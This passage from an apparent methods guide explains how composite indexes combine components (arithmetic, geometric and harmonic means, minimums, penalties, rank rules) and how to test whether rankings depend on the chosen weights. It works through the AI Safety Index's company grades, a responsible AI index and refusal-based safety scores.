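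|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Norway | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| Spain | 19 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 19 |

South Korea comes second under pairwise comparison because that method gives 46 per cent of the weight to exports and university enrolment, where the country does well. Norway ranks fifth or sixteenth, depending on the method. The same five countries fill the bottom five places under every method.

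## Combining the parts: averages, geometric means, minimums and penalties

Two index builders who agree on every weight can still rank the same companies differently if they use different formulas to combine the components. A weighted average lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. This compensation may be acceptable in an index of competitiveness, where better roads can reasonably make up for fewer patents, but it is harder to accept in an index of risk. If a company leaves its model weights unprotected, a thief can copy the model however good the company's whistleblowing policy is.

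In the Winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, the top company's higher grades offset a low one. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a D for existential safety, but it still came first with an overall score of 2.67 (C+) because it got an A- for information sharing, a B for risk assessment and a B- for governance.

### Four formulas

Suppose company A scores 80 on risk assessment, 80 on governance and 20 on security, while company B scores 58 on all three. The table gives their total scores with equal weights. A ranks first when the weight on security is below the value in the last column, if the other two components split the remaining weight equally.

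| | Formula | Company A | Company B | A leads if security's weight is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Σ w_k x_k | 60 | 58 | 37% |
| Weighted geometric mean | Π x_k^(w_k) | 50.4 | 58 | 23% |
| Harmonic mean | 1 / Σ (w_k / x_k) | 40 | 58 | 13% |
| Minimum | min x_k | 20 | 58 | No weight |

A leads only on the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so one low score lowers the composite more. The harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the scores and inverts the result, which lowers the composite further. The minimum is just the lowest score.

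A weight means something different in each formula. In an arithmetic mean it sets a fixed rate of exchange, but in a geometric or harmonic mean the rate also depends on the scores. Munda and Nardo's general formula, the ratio of the total score's derivatives with respect to the two components, gives the gain on component r that offsets each point lost on component j, for small changes:

- Arithmetic mean: w_j / w_r
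- Geometric mean: (w_j / w_r) × (x_r / x_j)
- Harmonic mean: (w_j / w_r) × (x_r / x_j)²

Company A scores 80 on governance and 20 on security. With equal weights, it can offset a small loss on security with an equal gain on governance under the arithmetic mean. The gain must be four times the loss under the geometric mean (80/20) and sixteen times under the harmonic mean. Under the harmonic mean, A can't offset the loss of a whole point on security, because that would take 21 more points on governance and only 20 are left on the scale.

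In a geometric mean, weights set the trade-off between percentage changes in the component scores, rather than changes in points. If governance has a weight of 0.3, raising its score by 1 per cent raises the total by about 0.3 per cent. If the total is instead the lowest component score, weights have no effect.

The OECD notes that the geometric mean also gives subjects more reason to improve their weakest areas. If company A raises its security score from 20 to 30, its geometric mean rises by 7.3 points, but raising governance from 80 to 90 adds only 2.0. With the arithmetic mean, either improvement adds 3.3 points, so A has no reason to start with security unless it is easier to improve. The choice of mean can also change real rankings. In the OECD's equally weighted version of the Technology Achievement Index, South Korea ranks fifth with the arithmetic mean and sixteenth with the geometric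 mean.

These four formulas all belong to one family, (Σ w_k x_k^p)^(1/p), so a builder can also choose something between them. Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p goes to −∞. Companies A and B tie when p is about 0.76. A ranks first at p = 0.9 and B ranks first at p = 0.5, so the choice of p needs as much justification as the choice of a weight.

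### When strengths can make up for a weakness

Whether a high score on one component should offset a low score on another depends on how the components work together. Suppose three safeguards fail independently, and each score is the percentage of attacks that one safeguard stops. Three situations then require different formulas.

| Situation | What determines the share of attacks stopped | Company A | Company B |
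|---|---|---|---|
| Each safeguard guards a separate route, and attackers pick a route at random | Arithmetic mean | 60% | 58% |
| Each safeguard guards a separate route, and attackers pick the weakest | Minimum | 20% | 58% |
| The safeguards stand one behind another, and an attack must pass all three | 1 minus the product of the failure rates | 96.8% | 92.6% |

In the last situation, company A is better protected than company B despite its weak safeguard, because the other two stop most of what it misses. Letting strong scores compensate for weak ones is legitimate when safeguards back one another up, but misleading when each covers a route that the others leave open and an adversary can look for the gap. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies this weakest-link reasoning to the whole industry, since an attacker can try another model when one refuses.

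Most AI scorecards mix these situations. Monitoring a model and filtering its answers are layers of defense against the same misuse, but neither protects the model from theft. The OECD warns that an arithmetic mean leaves out such interactions, because it assumes that the amount of one component needed to offset a loss in another doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. Its example is acid pollution, where several pollutants together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects.

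The builder also has to apply the formula at the right level. Suppose a company scores 0 for protecting its model weights and 100 on three other security indicators. If the builder averages the indicators within each domain, security gets 75, and a geometric mean or minimum across domains would be calculated from that strong score rather than the 0. To keep the average from hiding a failure on a critical safeguard, the builder must use the geometric mean or minimum within the domain, or give the safeguard its own domain.

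### Zeros

If company A's security score falls from 20 to 0, its arithmetic mean falls from 60 to 53.3, but its geometric mean falls to 0. A company that scores 0 on every component also has a geometric mean of 0, so the two companies tie. The harmonic mean has the same problem, since it approaches 0 as any component does.

Zeros are common in published indexes because min-max normalisation gives the worst subject on each indicator a score of zero, and the AI Safety Index counts an F as zero. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave both xAI and Z.ai an F for existential safety, so a geometric mean of the domain grades would give both companies an overall score of zero. Anthropic's six letter grades would have a geometric mean of 2.33, compared with an arithmetic mean of 2.50.

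A zero on one component makes the weighted geometric mean zero, even if that component has a small weight. The Global Index on Responsible AI gives AI policy a weight of 60 per cent, civil society engagement 10 per cent and enabling conditions 30 per cent. A country that scored 60, 0 and 70 on these pillars would have a weighted arithmetic mean of 57 and a weighted geometric mean of 0. Gaining one point on civil society engagement would raise its geometric mean to about 42.

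Replacing zeros with a small number makes the score depend on the builder's arbitrary choice of that number. Company A gets 18.6 with a security score of 1 instead of 0, but only 8.6 with a security score of 0.1.

Adeleke and colleagues describe another remedy, which the auditors of the responsible AI index used when they tested geometric means. The auditors added 50 to every pillar score, took the geometric mean and subtracted 50 from the result. For company A, this gives (130 × 130 × 70)^(1/3) − 50, or about 56. Company B still scores 58 and stays ahead, but A's penalty for uneven pillar scores shrinks from almost 10 points to about 4.

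| Constant added and then subtracted | Company A | Company A with 0 for security | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 0 | 58 |
| 10 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 58 |
| 50 | 55.8 | 44.5 | 58 |
| 200 | 58.4 | 50.3 | 58 |

The larger the constant, the closer the result comes to the arithmetic mean. Company A overtakes company B once the constant passes about 154. This happens because a geometric mean depends on ratios, and adding the same number to 20 and 80 brings their ratio closer to 1. Adding a constant to every score would not change a ranking based on arithmetic means. A builder who uses this method should therefore publish the constant and explain how severe a penalty it is meant to produce.

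### Penalties on top of an average

A builder can instead keep the arithmetic mean and add a penalty for failures an average should not hide. The published version of the responsible AI index penalizes government use of AI systems that pose unacceptable risks to rights or democratic processes. It multiplies a country's average, or raw score, by a factor that depends on the number of such systems. Its researchers found documented cases in 35 of the 135 countries.

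| Documented systems | Factor | Raw score of 80 becomes | Raw score of 50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 76.8 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 74.4 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 72.8 | 45.5 |
| 4 or more | 0.90 | 72.0 | 45.0 |

Adeleke and colleagues apply the penalty as a separate last step so that the indicator, pillar and dimension scores keep their meaning. They also say it keeps stronger performance elsewhere from fully offsetting documented misuse. This is true in the narrow sense that a country with such a system always scores lower than it would without one. Even a perfect raw score falls to 96 with one system and 90 with four.

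For most countries, however, improvements elsewhere can still make up the whole loss. A country with a raw score of 50 that deploys one unacceptable-risk system drops to 48. To return to 50, it needs a raw score of 50/0.96, or 52.1, and a single new gender equality policy can add enough, about 2.2 points. Three such policies on different subjects, each with an indicator weight of 4 per cent, would make up for four systems, because the penalty is capped at 10 per cent.

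The size of the penalty also creates odd incentives. The first system deducts 4 per cent of the raw score, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. A fifth would deduct nothing, though no country has more than four documented cases so far. Because the penalty is proportional, the same system takes more than twice as many points from a country with a raw score of 80 as from one with 30. This could make sense if well-governed countries have less excuse, but people in the lower-scoring country are no better protected from the system.

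To choose a stronger factor, the builder could decide on the largest gain elsewhere that should not make up for misuse. For a country with a raw score of R and a gain of g, the factor has to be below R / (R + g). If a gain of 20 points should not be enough for a country with 50, the factor must be below 50/70, or about 0.71. Alternatively, the builder could cap the score of any country with an unacceptable-risk system at, for instance, 50. Gains elsewhere could not raise such a country's score above 50, but a country with a raw score of 45 would lose no points.

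One good reason to keep the penalty mild is that the index counts documented cases, and journalists and civil society groups can document more where they work freely. A severe penalty could lower the score of an open country below that of a secretive one that uses more such systems.

### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Compensation causes a different problem when a score combines two conflicting aims. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, introduces a Safety Index for AI models that combines the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses with the percentage of harmless requests it answers. If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first. Both kinds of request concern the same types of harm, so a model that refuses to discuss a dangerous subject at all loses points on the harmless ones.

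Artificial Analysis combines the two rates with a "refusal-weighted mean". It gives refusals priority because the first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. If this is an ordinary weighted average and refusals have a weight of w, the score is

S = w × (harmful requests refused) + (1 − w) × (harmless requests answered)

A model that refuses every request scores 100 for refusing harmful requests and 0 for answering harmless ones, so its weighted average is 100w, where w is the weight on refusals. That is 67 if w is two thirds and 75 if w is three quarters. A model that refuses 60 per cent of harmful requests and answers 90 per cent of harmless ones gets 70 and 67.5 with the same weights, and it falls behind the model that refuses everything once w passes 69 per cent. If it refused 95 per cent of harmful requests instead, it would fall behind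 only once w passed about 95 per cent. Giving refusals more weight therefore does little harm at the top of the ranking, but lower down it can put a model that answers nothing above a more useful one.

With a harmonic mean, a rate of 0 brings the whole score to 0, whatever the weights. HiveTrace uses a harmonic mean on its leaderboard of guardrails, which are filters that screen content for AI systems. It combines the share of safe content a filter lets through with the share of harmful content it catches. A filter that blocks everything gets 0, and one with rates of 60 and 90 per cent gets 72.

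HiveTrace then takes another harmonic mean over related datasets. This pulls the group's score toward the weakest dataset, but HiveTrace overstates the effect in saying that the weakest dataset defines the score. With scores of 90, 90 and 30, the harmonic mean is 54, compared with an average of 70.

*Libra-Leaderboard* (2025), which ranks language models on both performance and safety, replaces the average with a measure of distance from the best possible score. With ordinary straight-line distance, a model with 90 for performance and 50 for safety is √(10² + 50²), or about 51, points from a perfect 100 on both. A model with 70 on each is only about 42 points away, so it ranks higher although both average 70. But high performance can still make up for a safety score of zero. A model with 100 for performance and 0 for safety is 100 points away, so it ranks ahead of a model with 25 on each,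 which is about 106 points away.

### Rules that use only ranks

Some rules avoid exchange rates between scores by using only the subjects' rank order on each component. The Borda rule gives a subject one point for every subject it beats on a component, then adds up the points across components, with or without weights. The Copeland rule compares subjects in pairs. The subject that leads on components with more than half the total weight wins the pair, and subjects are ranked by their wins and losses.

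Munda and Nardo argue that builders who want weights to express importance should use pairwise majority rules like this, because a large lead on one component then can't make up for losses on others. But a company can still win under such a rule despite a severe weakness. Company A beats company B on risk assessment and governance, so with equal weights it wins under both Borda and Copeland. It would still win if it scored 59, 59 and 0 and B scored 58 on all three components. Both rules ignore the size of each difference, which an assessor needs to tell a minor gap from a dangerous one.

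Rank-based rules have other weaknesses. In one of the OECD's examples, four countries get Borda scores of 13, 12, 11 and 6. When the OECD removes the last country, the order of the other three reverses, though none of their results have changed. A company could therefore move up or down a ranking because a much weaker competitor left it. Majority comparisons are less prone to such reversals, but they can produce a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

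A majority rule can also let one component determine the ranking. The OECD says that no dimension should have more than half the weight. The responsible AI index gives AI policy 60 per cent of the weight, so under a majority rule the country with the higher policy score would rank higher in every comparison, and the other two pillars would matter only when policy scores were tied.

### The case for averaging

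The arithmetic mean is the easiest formula to check. Company A's 60 consists of 26.7 points from risk assessment, 26.7 from governance and 6.7 from security, rounded. If A improves its security score by 30 points, its total rises by 10. Under a geometric mean, the effect of the same improvement depends on A's other scores.

Averages are also less affected by errors in the scores, which matters when much of the evidence is expert judgement. Suppose each of A's scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The resulting standard deviation is 5.8 points for the arithmetic mean, about 8.9 for the geometric mean and about 10 for the minimum. The geometric mean varies more than the arithmetic mean because it is more sensitive to errors in the weak security score.

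The minimum is also biased downwards when a subject's scores are close together, because the score with the most negative error sets the total. If company B's true scores are all 58 and the errors follow a normal distribution, its expected minimum is 49.5. With six components instead of three, it would be 45.3. A builder using the minimum could therefore make balanced subjects look worse just by adding components.

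An average also rises when a company improves in only one area, while a minimum may not. If company A raised governance from 80 to 100, its minimum would stay at 20. In the Winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a lowest grade of D, so using the minimum would tie them, although their published scores range from 2.67 to 2.08.

Adeleke and colleagues cite countries' low scores as a reason to keep the arithmetic mean. Countries have only recently begun to make policies on responsible AI, and many score zero or close to it on several indicators. A formula that pulled all of their overall scores towards zero would hide the difference between a government that has started making these policies and one that has not.

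This argument is strongest for policies that a country can build up one at a time. It doesn't justify letting those policies cancel out a dangerous practice, so a builder may want to average most components and set a strict limit for a few. The limit needs reliable evidence, because an error in that evidence changes the result abruptly. If the evidence is too weak, the builder can still show the lowest component score beside the average. Company A would then appear with an average of 60 and a lowest score of 20, and company B with 58 for both.

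## Testing whether other weights change the ranking

After a builder chooses weights and a formula, an auditor can check how much the ranking depends on the weights. The quickest check only compares component scores, while the most thorough recomputes the index thousands of times. The AI Safety Index has only nine companies and six domains, so we can do most of the work by hand.

The Future of Life Institute's domain letters for the Summer 2026 edition convert to these grade points:

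| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Average | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
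| Z.ai | 0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The averages are 0.06 to 0.31 points below the published scores, which is consistent with scores being rounded down to letter grades. The most detail is lost with an F, which covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. Rounding also puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai here. The results below use the letter grades unless they mention published scores, which help show how reliable the letter-based results are.

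### Dominance

One company dominates another if it scores at least as well on every component and better on at least one. No set of positive weights can then put the other company ahead in a weighted average. An auditor can check for dominance just by comparing the two companies' rows in the table.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta rank in that order in every domain, with some ties, so each dominates the next. One company dominates the other in 31 of the 36 pairs. The exceptions are Meta paired with Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, and xAI paired with Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. In each of these pairs, one company scores higher on Current Harms and the other on Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks. The top three places and Mistral's last place therefore stay the same under any positive weights, and only the order from fourth to eighth can change.

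Dominance doesn't depend on how the letter grades convert to numbers. Foster, McGillivray and Seth show in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (2012) that it holds under any change of scale that keeps the order of scores on each component. This is useful because nobody can prove that the step from F to D- is worth 0.7 points and the step from D- to D only 0.3.

Dominance is common when components rank subjects similarly. With two components and no ties, one subject dominates another exactly when both components put them in the same order, so the share of pairs in which one subject dominates is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation between the components. *Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2013) studies this link in indexes of human development, economic freedom and environmental performance. The domains of the AI Safety Index correlate strongly, which helps explain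 why changing the weights can reverse so few of its pairs.

Rounding scores to letter grades weakens the result for the top companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ in Risk Assessment, but the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI leads that domain, so Anthropic does not dominate OpenAI on unrounded scores. Google DeepMind could also be ahead of OpenAI on Current Harms or Information Sharing, where they have the same letter grades. But Google DeepMind has a higher letter grade than Meta in all six domains, so it dominates Meta with or without rounding.

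### The threshold weight

When neither company dominates, an auditor can calculate the weight at which they change places. Let w be the weight on component k, and suppose the other weights keep their proportions to one another as w changes. Let d be the first company's lead over the second on component k, and D its lead on the weighted average of the rest. A negative lead means that it is behind. Its overall lead is

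L(w) = wd + (1 − w)D = D + w(d − D)

Setting this to zero gives the threshold weight:

w* = −D / (d − D)

If d and D have opposite signs, w* lies between 0 and 1, and the two companies swap ranks at that weight. If d and D have the same sign, no weight on component k reverses the companies' order, although changing the proportions among the other components still might.

Z.ai leads xAI by 1.7 points on Current Harms but trails it on the average of the other five domains, 0.34 to 0.54, so D is −0.20. The threshold is 0.20/1.90, or 10.5 per cent. Z.ai ranks ahead only if the weight on Current Harms is above that threshold, and the current weight is 16.7 per cent.

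Meta trails Z.ai by 1.0 on Current Harms but leads by 0.78 on the average of the rest. It falls behind only if Current Harms weighs more than 0.78/1.78, or 43.8 per cent. Repeating the calculation for the other three reversible pairs gives the whole order from fourth to eighth place:

| Weight on Current Harms | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.4% | Meta | xAI | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | DeepSeek |
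| 3.4% to 10.5% | Meta | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | Z.ai | DeepSeek |
| 10.5% to 36.4% | Meta | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | xAI | DeepSeek |
| 36.4% to 39.0% | Meta | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | DeepSeek | xAI |
| 39.0% to 43.8% | Alibaba Cloud | Meta | Z.ai | DeepSeek | xAI |
| Above 43.8% | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | Meta | DeepSeek | xAI |

Z.ai's place above xAI is safer than the rounded letter grades suggest. Z.ai leads by 0.23 in the published scores, about twice its lead on letters, so its leads in the six domains must add up to 6 × 0.23 = 1.38. Its lead on Current Harms must be below 2.0, because its C- stands for less than 2.0 and xAI's F for at least 0. The other five leads then add up to more than 1.38 − 2.0 = −0.62, or −0.124 on average. If those five domains keep equal weights, the weight on Current Harms would have to fall below 0.124/2.124, or about 6 per cent, before xAI could overtake Z.ai.

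By the same reasoning, the threshold for Meta and Z.ai is between 38 and 49 per cent. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on Risk Assessment must be less than 0.4, since a C+ runs from 2.3 to just under 2.7. Anthropic is 0.38 ahead overall, so OpenAI would pass it only if Risk Assessment had at least 57 per cent of the weight.

Testing the weight of only one component can make a ranking look more stable than it is, because changing another component's weight may reverse the same pair. With letter grades, xAI passes Z.ai if the weight on Current Harms falls below 10.5 per cent or the weight on Risk Assessment rises above 28.6 per cent. If both weights change at once, smaller changes are enough to reverse the pair.

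### How far all the weights can move

Foster and colleagues offer a measure that covers every direction of change. It mixes the original weights w⁰ with any other set of weights v:

w = (1 − ε)w⁰ + εv

The number ε is the share of the total weight that a critic can reassign in any way. With ε = 0.2, for instance, each original weight shrinks by a fifth, and the critic distributes the freed 20 per cent.

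Let A be the leader's overall lead under the original weights. Let B be the rival's largest lead on any single component. The critic does the most damage by putting everything on that component, which leaves the leader with a lead of (1 − ε)A − εB. This stays positive while ε is below

r = A / (A + B)

If the rival leads on nothing, B counts as 0 and r is 1, which is the case of dominance. The measure also works for a geometric mean if no score is zero and the auditor first takes logarithms of the scores.

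In the paper's example from the 2004 Human Development Index, Australia leads Sweden by 0.006 and Ireland leads Canada by the same margin. Australia scores higher than Sweden on all three components, so r is 100 per cent. Canada leads Ireland by 0.037 on health, so r for that pair is only 14.3 per cent. The AI Safety Index has a similar contrast. On letter grades, OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by only 0.15, but no positive weights can reverse their order, while other weights can eliminate Meta's much larger lead of 0.48 over Z.ai.

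For Meta and Z.ai, A is 0.48 and B is 1.0, so r is 0.33. If a critic puts that third of the weight on Current Harms, its total weight rises to about 44 per cent, which is the threshold found above.

However, r can make a pair's ranking look more robust than it is, because the mixture takes weight from every component in proportion, including some that make no difference to the pair. Moving weight directly from the component where the leader's lead is largest to the one where it is smallest would reduce the overall lead faster. Each percentage point moved reduces it by a hundredth of the difference between those two component leads. Dividing the overall lead by that difference gives the smallest share of the total weight that would have to move to bring the companies level, provided that the first component has at least that much weight.

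| Leader and rival | Lead | r | Smallest transfer of weight that brings them level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Z.ai | 0.48 | 32.6% | 21.0 points, from Risk Assessment and Governance to Current Harms |
| Meta, Alibaba Cloud | 0.37 | 26.8% | 15.9 points, from Risk Assessment to Current Harms |
| Alibaba Cloud, xAI | 0.23 | 25.0% | 9.7 points, from Current Harms to Risk Assessment |
| xAI, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 23.6% | 12.7 points, from Safety Frameworks to Current Harms |
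| Z.ai, xAI | 0.12 | 14.3% | 4.9 points, from Current Harms to Risk Assessment |

Z.ai still ranks above xAI if a critic chooses how to distribute a seventh of the total weight. But when scores are calculated from letter grades, its lead disappears if 5 percentage points of weight move from Current Harms to Risk Assessment, leaving them at about 12 and 22 per cent. Many people would find those weights as reasonable as 16.7 per cent each.

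### A few named profiles

Thresholds show where a ranking changes, but most readers want to see the ranking under weights that somebody would defend. An auditor can recompute the index for a few such sets of weights, each named for its purpose. In the table, "existential safety first" gives Existential Safety half the weight and the other five domains 10 per cent each. "Present harms first" does the same for Current Harms. "Catastrophic risk" gives 25 per cent each to Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, and splits the rest equally among the other three domains. Ranks are in brackets.

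| Company | Equal weights | Existential safety first | Present harms first | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 (1) | 2.05 (1) | 2.61 (1) | 2.33 (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (2) | 1.78 (2) | 2.06 (2) | 2.03 (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 (3) | 1.57 (3) | 1.97 (3) | 1.86 (3) |
| Meta | 1.05 (4) | 0.63 (4) | 0.91 (6) | 1.03 (4) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 (5) | 0.41 (5) | 1.09 (4) | 0.46 (6) |
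| Z.ai | 0.57 (6) | 0.34 (6) | 1.02 (5) | 0.40 (7) |
| xAI | 0.45 (7) | 0.27 (7) | 0.27 (8) | 0.51 (5) |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 (8) | 0.14 (8) | 0.42 (7) | 0.12 (8) |
| Mistral | 0.12 (9) | 0.07 (9) | 0.07 (9) | 0.06 (9) |

Giving Existential Safety half the weight lowers Anthropic's score from 2.55 to 2.05, or from C+ to C on the index's scale, but doesn't change any company's rank. The six companies below Google DeepMind all have an F in that domain, which counts as zero, so giving it more weight shrinks their scores by the same factor and can't change their order. The weight still has a large effect on how safe the leading companies look, which a test based only on ranks misses.

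The catastrophic-risk profile also emphasises extreme dangers, but it moves xAI from seventh place to fifth. Unlike Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, xAI has published a safety framework, and its risk assessment earned a D-. Someone who cares most about catastrophic risk might therefore keep the ranking unchanged or move xAI up two places, depending on which domains they think address that risk.

Named profiles are easy to explain and check, but an auditor who tries only three or four can miss the fragile pairs. For example, the order stays the same if Information Sharing is dropped or if the domains are weighted by their number of indicators. A publisher could report these two profiles and "existential safety first", and truthfully say that the ranking passed three tests.

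### Random weights

To avoid choosing profiles, an auditor can draw thousands of sets of weights at random, recompute the ranking for each set, and count how often each subject takes each rank. A subject's rank interval is the range that contains the middle 90 per cent of its ranks. The auditor can also report the share of draws in which each subject comes first, or in which one subject ranks above another.

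The auditor can make every set of positive weights that adds up to 1 equally likely by drawing a number for each component from an exponential distribution and dividing each number by the total. Drawing the numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 instead produces too many sets close to equal weights.

Some of the results don't need a simulation. Suppose a rival leads on only one component, by b, and trails on the others by a₁, a₂ and so on. The share of all possible weights that puts the rival ahead is

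Π b / (b + a_i)

Z.ai leads Meta by 1.0 on Current Harms and trails by 1.3, 1.0, 0, 1.3 and 0.3 elsewhere. It therefore ranks above Meta under 1/(2.3 × 2.0 × 1.0 × 2.3 × 1.3), or 7.3 per cent, of all possible weights. Similar calculations for the other pairs give the share of weights under which each company takes each place, in rounded percentages:

| Company | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 90 per cent rank interval |
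|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 90 | 3 | 7 | | | 4th to 6th |
| Alibaba Cloud | 10 | 67 | 22 | | | 4th to 6th |
| Z.ai | | 7 | 53 | 40 | | 5th to 7th |
| xAI | | 22 | 18 | 46 | 14 | 5th to 8th |
| DeepSeek | | | | 14 | 86 | 7th or 8th |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral keep their places under all positive weights, so Anthropic ranks first in every draw. But only about 45 per cent of all possible weights produce the same complete order as equal weights. Readers can therefore rely on the ranking to see which company did best, but not on the letter grades to compare xAI with Z.ai.

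These shares measure how many sets of weights lead to a result, not the probability that one company is safer than another. Treating every set as equally likely is a choice, and it means including some very uneven weights. With six components, the largest weight averages 41 per cent and the smallest averages less than 3. Few people building a composite score would choose weights this uneven, and using weights closer to equal would make the lower ranks look more stable.

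Auditors of established indexes commonly publish rank intervals. The *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) gives intervals for the ranks of 139 economies, based on a simulation that varies the treatment of missing data and the aggregation formula as well as the weights. The JRC notes that every published rank lies within its interval. This is reassuring only if the intervals are narrow, because a rank of 50 lies within an interval of 20 to 80 as well as one of 49 to 51.

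#### Narrow bands

Many auditors draw weights from a band around the original ones instead of allowing all possible weights. This excludes absurd weights, but a narrow enough band makes almost any index look stable.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) scores industries and companies on the gap between their current use of AI and what it could do for them. To test the weights on the six dimensions of the industry score, Barr varied them by 5 per cent in 10,000 random draws. The nine industries in the test moved by 0.19 places on average, and no pair swapped order in more than 5 per cent of draws. Barr concludes that the rankings are "determined by the data, not by weighting choices".

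The test is too weak to support that conclusion. A variation of 5 per cent moves a weight of 0.20 only to between 0.19 and 0.21, and people who disagree about priorities differ by far more. Running more draws only gives a more precise estimate of the effect of these tiny changes. Barr's two results are also hard to reconcile. Each swapped pair adds at most two places to the combined shift in ranks, so an average shift of 0.19 over nine industries requires about 0.86 swapped pairs per draw. If no pair swaps in more than 5 per cent of draws, at least 17 of the 36 pairs must be able to swap, which would be surprising with such small changes in the weights.

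An auditor can calculate how wide a band has to be before it can reverse a pair. Multiply each of the leader's component leads and deficits by its original weight, and let P be the total of the leads and N the total of the deficits. If every weight can rise or fall by a fraction t before rescaling, the worst case for the leader shrinks P by t and enlarges N by t. A reversal is possible only if

t > (P − N) / (P + N)

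Equal weights cancel out of the calculation. On letter grades, Z.ai leads xAI by 1.7 on Current Harms and trails by 0.7 and 0.3 on two other domains. Its net lead is 0.7 and the gaps total 2.7, so t must exceed 0.7/2.7, or 26 per cent, to reverse the pair. The other reversible pairs need bands of at least 41 per cent. A simulation that varied the AI Safety Index's weights by up to 25 per cent would therefore not change the order on letter grades, however many draws it used.

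| How much each weight can vary before rescaling | Share of draws in which xAI beats Z.ai |
|---|---|
| 5% either way | 0% |
| 25% either way | 0% |
| 50% either way | 11% |
| From zero to double | 29% |
| All possible weights equally likely | 40% |

Auditors should also say whether a band is in per cent or in percentage points. Varying a weight of 16.7 per cent by 5 per cent gives a range of 15.8 to 17.5, whereas varying it by 5 percentage points gives 11.7 to 21.7. The wider range is enough for xAI to pass Z.ai on letters.

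A better way to choose the band is to base it on how people disagree about the weights. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, note that earlier tests gave too little guidance on which alternative weights to try. In their method, the parties first agree on the smallest and largest weight each component may have. This should be easier than agreeing on exact weights, because they only have to rule out weights that none of them would defend.

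Suppose everyone agrees that each domain of the AI Safety Index should get between 10 and 30 per cent of the weight. One company's lead over another is linear in the weights, so we can find the smallest lead by checking the corners of the permitted region, without random draws. Meta's lead over Alibaba Cloud is smallest when Current Harms and Existential Safety get 30 per cent each and the other domains get 10 per cent each. Meta still leads by 0.02, and it leads Z.ai by more, so it keeps fourth place. The same check shows that xAI can pass both Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and that DeepSeek can pass xAI. Using the letter grades, a publisher working within these limits could report the first four places as settled and Mistral as last, and leave the four companies in between unranked.

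### Which choice moves the ranks

Weights are only one of the choices made in building a composite score. Uncertainty analysis varies several choices together to measure how much the ranks move, and sensitivity analysis then identifies which choice is responsible. Changing one choice at a time can miss combinations that affect the ranks, so the OECD recommends varying all of them in the same simulation.

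Let Y be the result of interest, such as a company's rank, and let X_i be one of the choices. The first-order index measures how much of the variance in Y comes from X_i alone:

S_i = V[E(Y | X_i)] / V(Y)

This is the same ratio that Paruolo and colleagues use to measure a component's influence, but here it describes a choice made by the builder. The total-effect index adds every interaction that involves X_i:

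S_Ti = E[V(Y | X_~i)] / V(Y)

X_~i stands for all the choices except X_i. To calculate the numerator, the auditor holds X_~i fixed, measures how much Y varies as X_i changes, and averages the result over all settings of X_~i.

Suppose the builder of the AI Safety Index faces two choices that could affect xAI's rank, each with two equally likely options. The builder can use equal weights or the catastrophic-risk profile, and can keep or drop Current Harms. If the builder drops it, the other weights keep their proportions.

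| | Keep Current Harms | Drop Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 7th | 5th |
| Catastrophic-risk weights | 5th | 5th |

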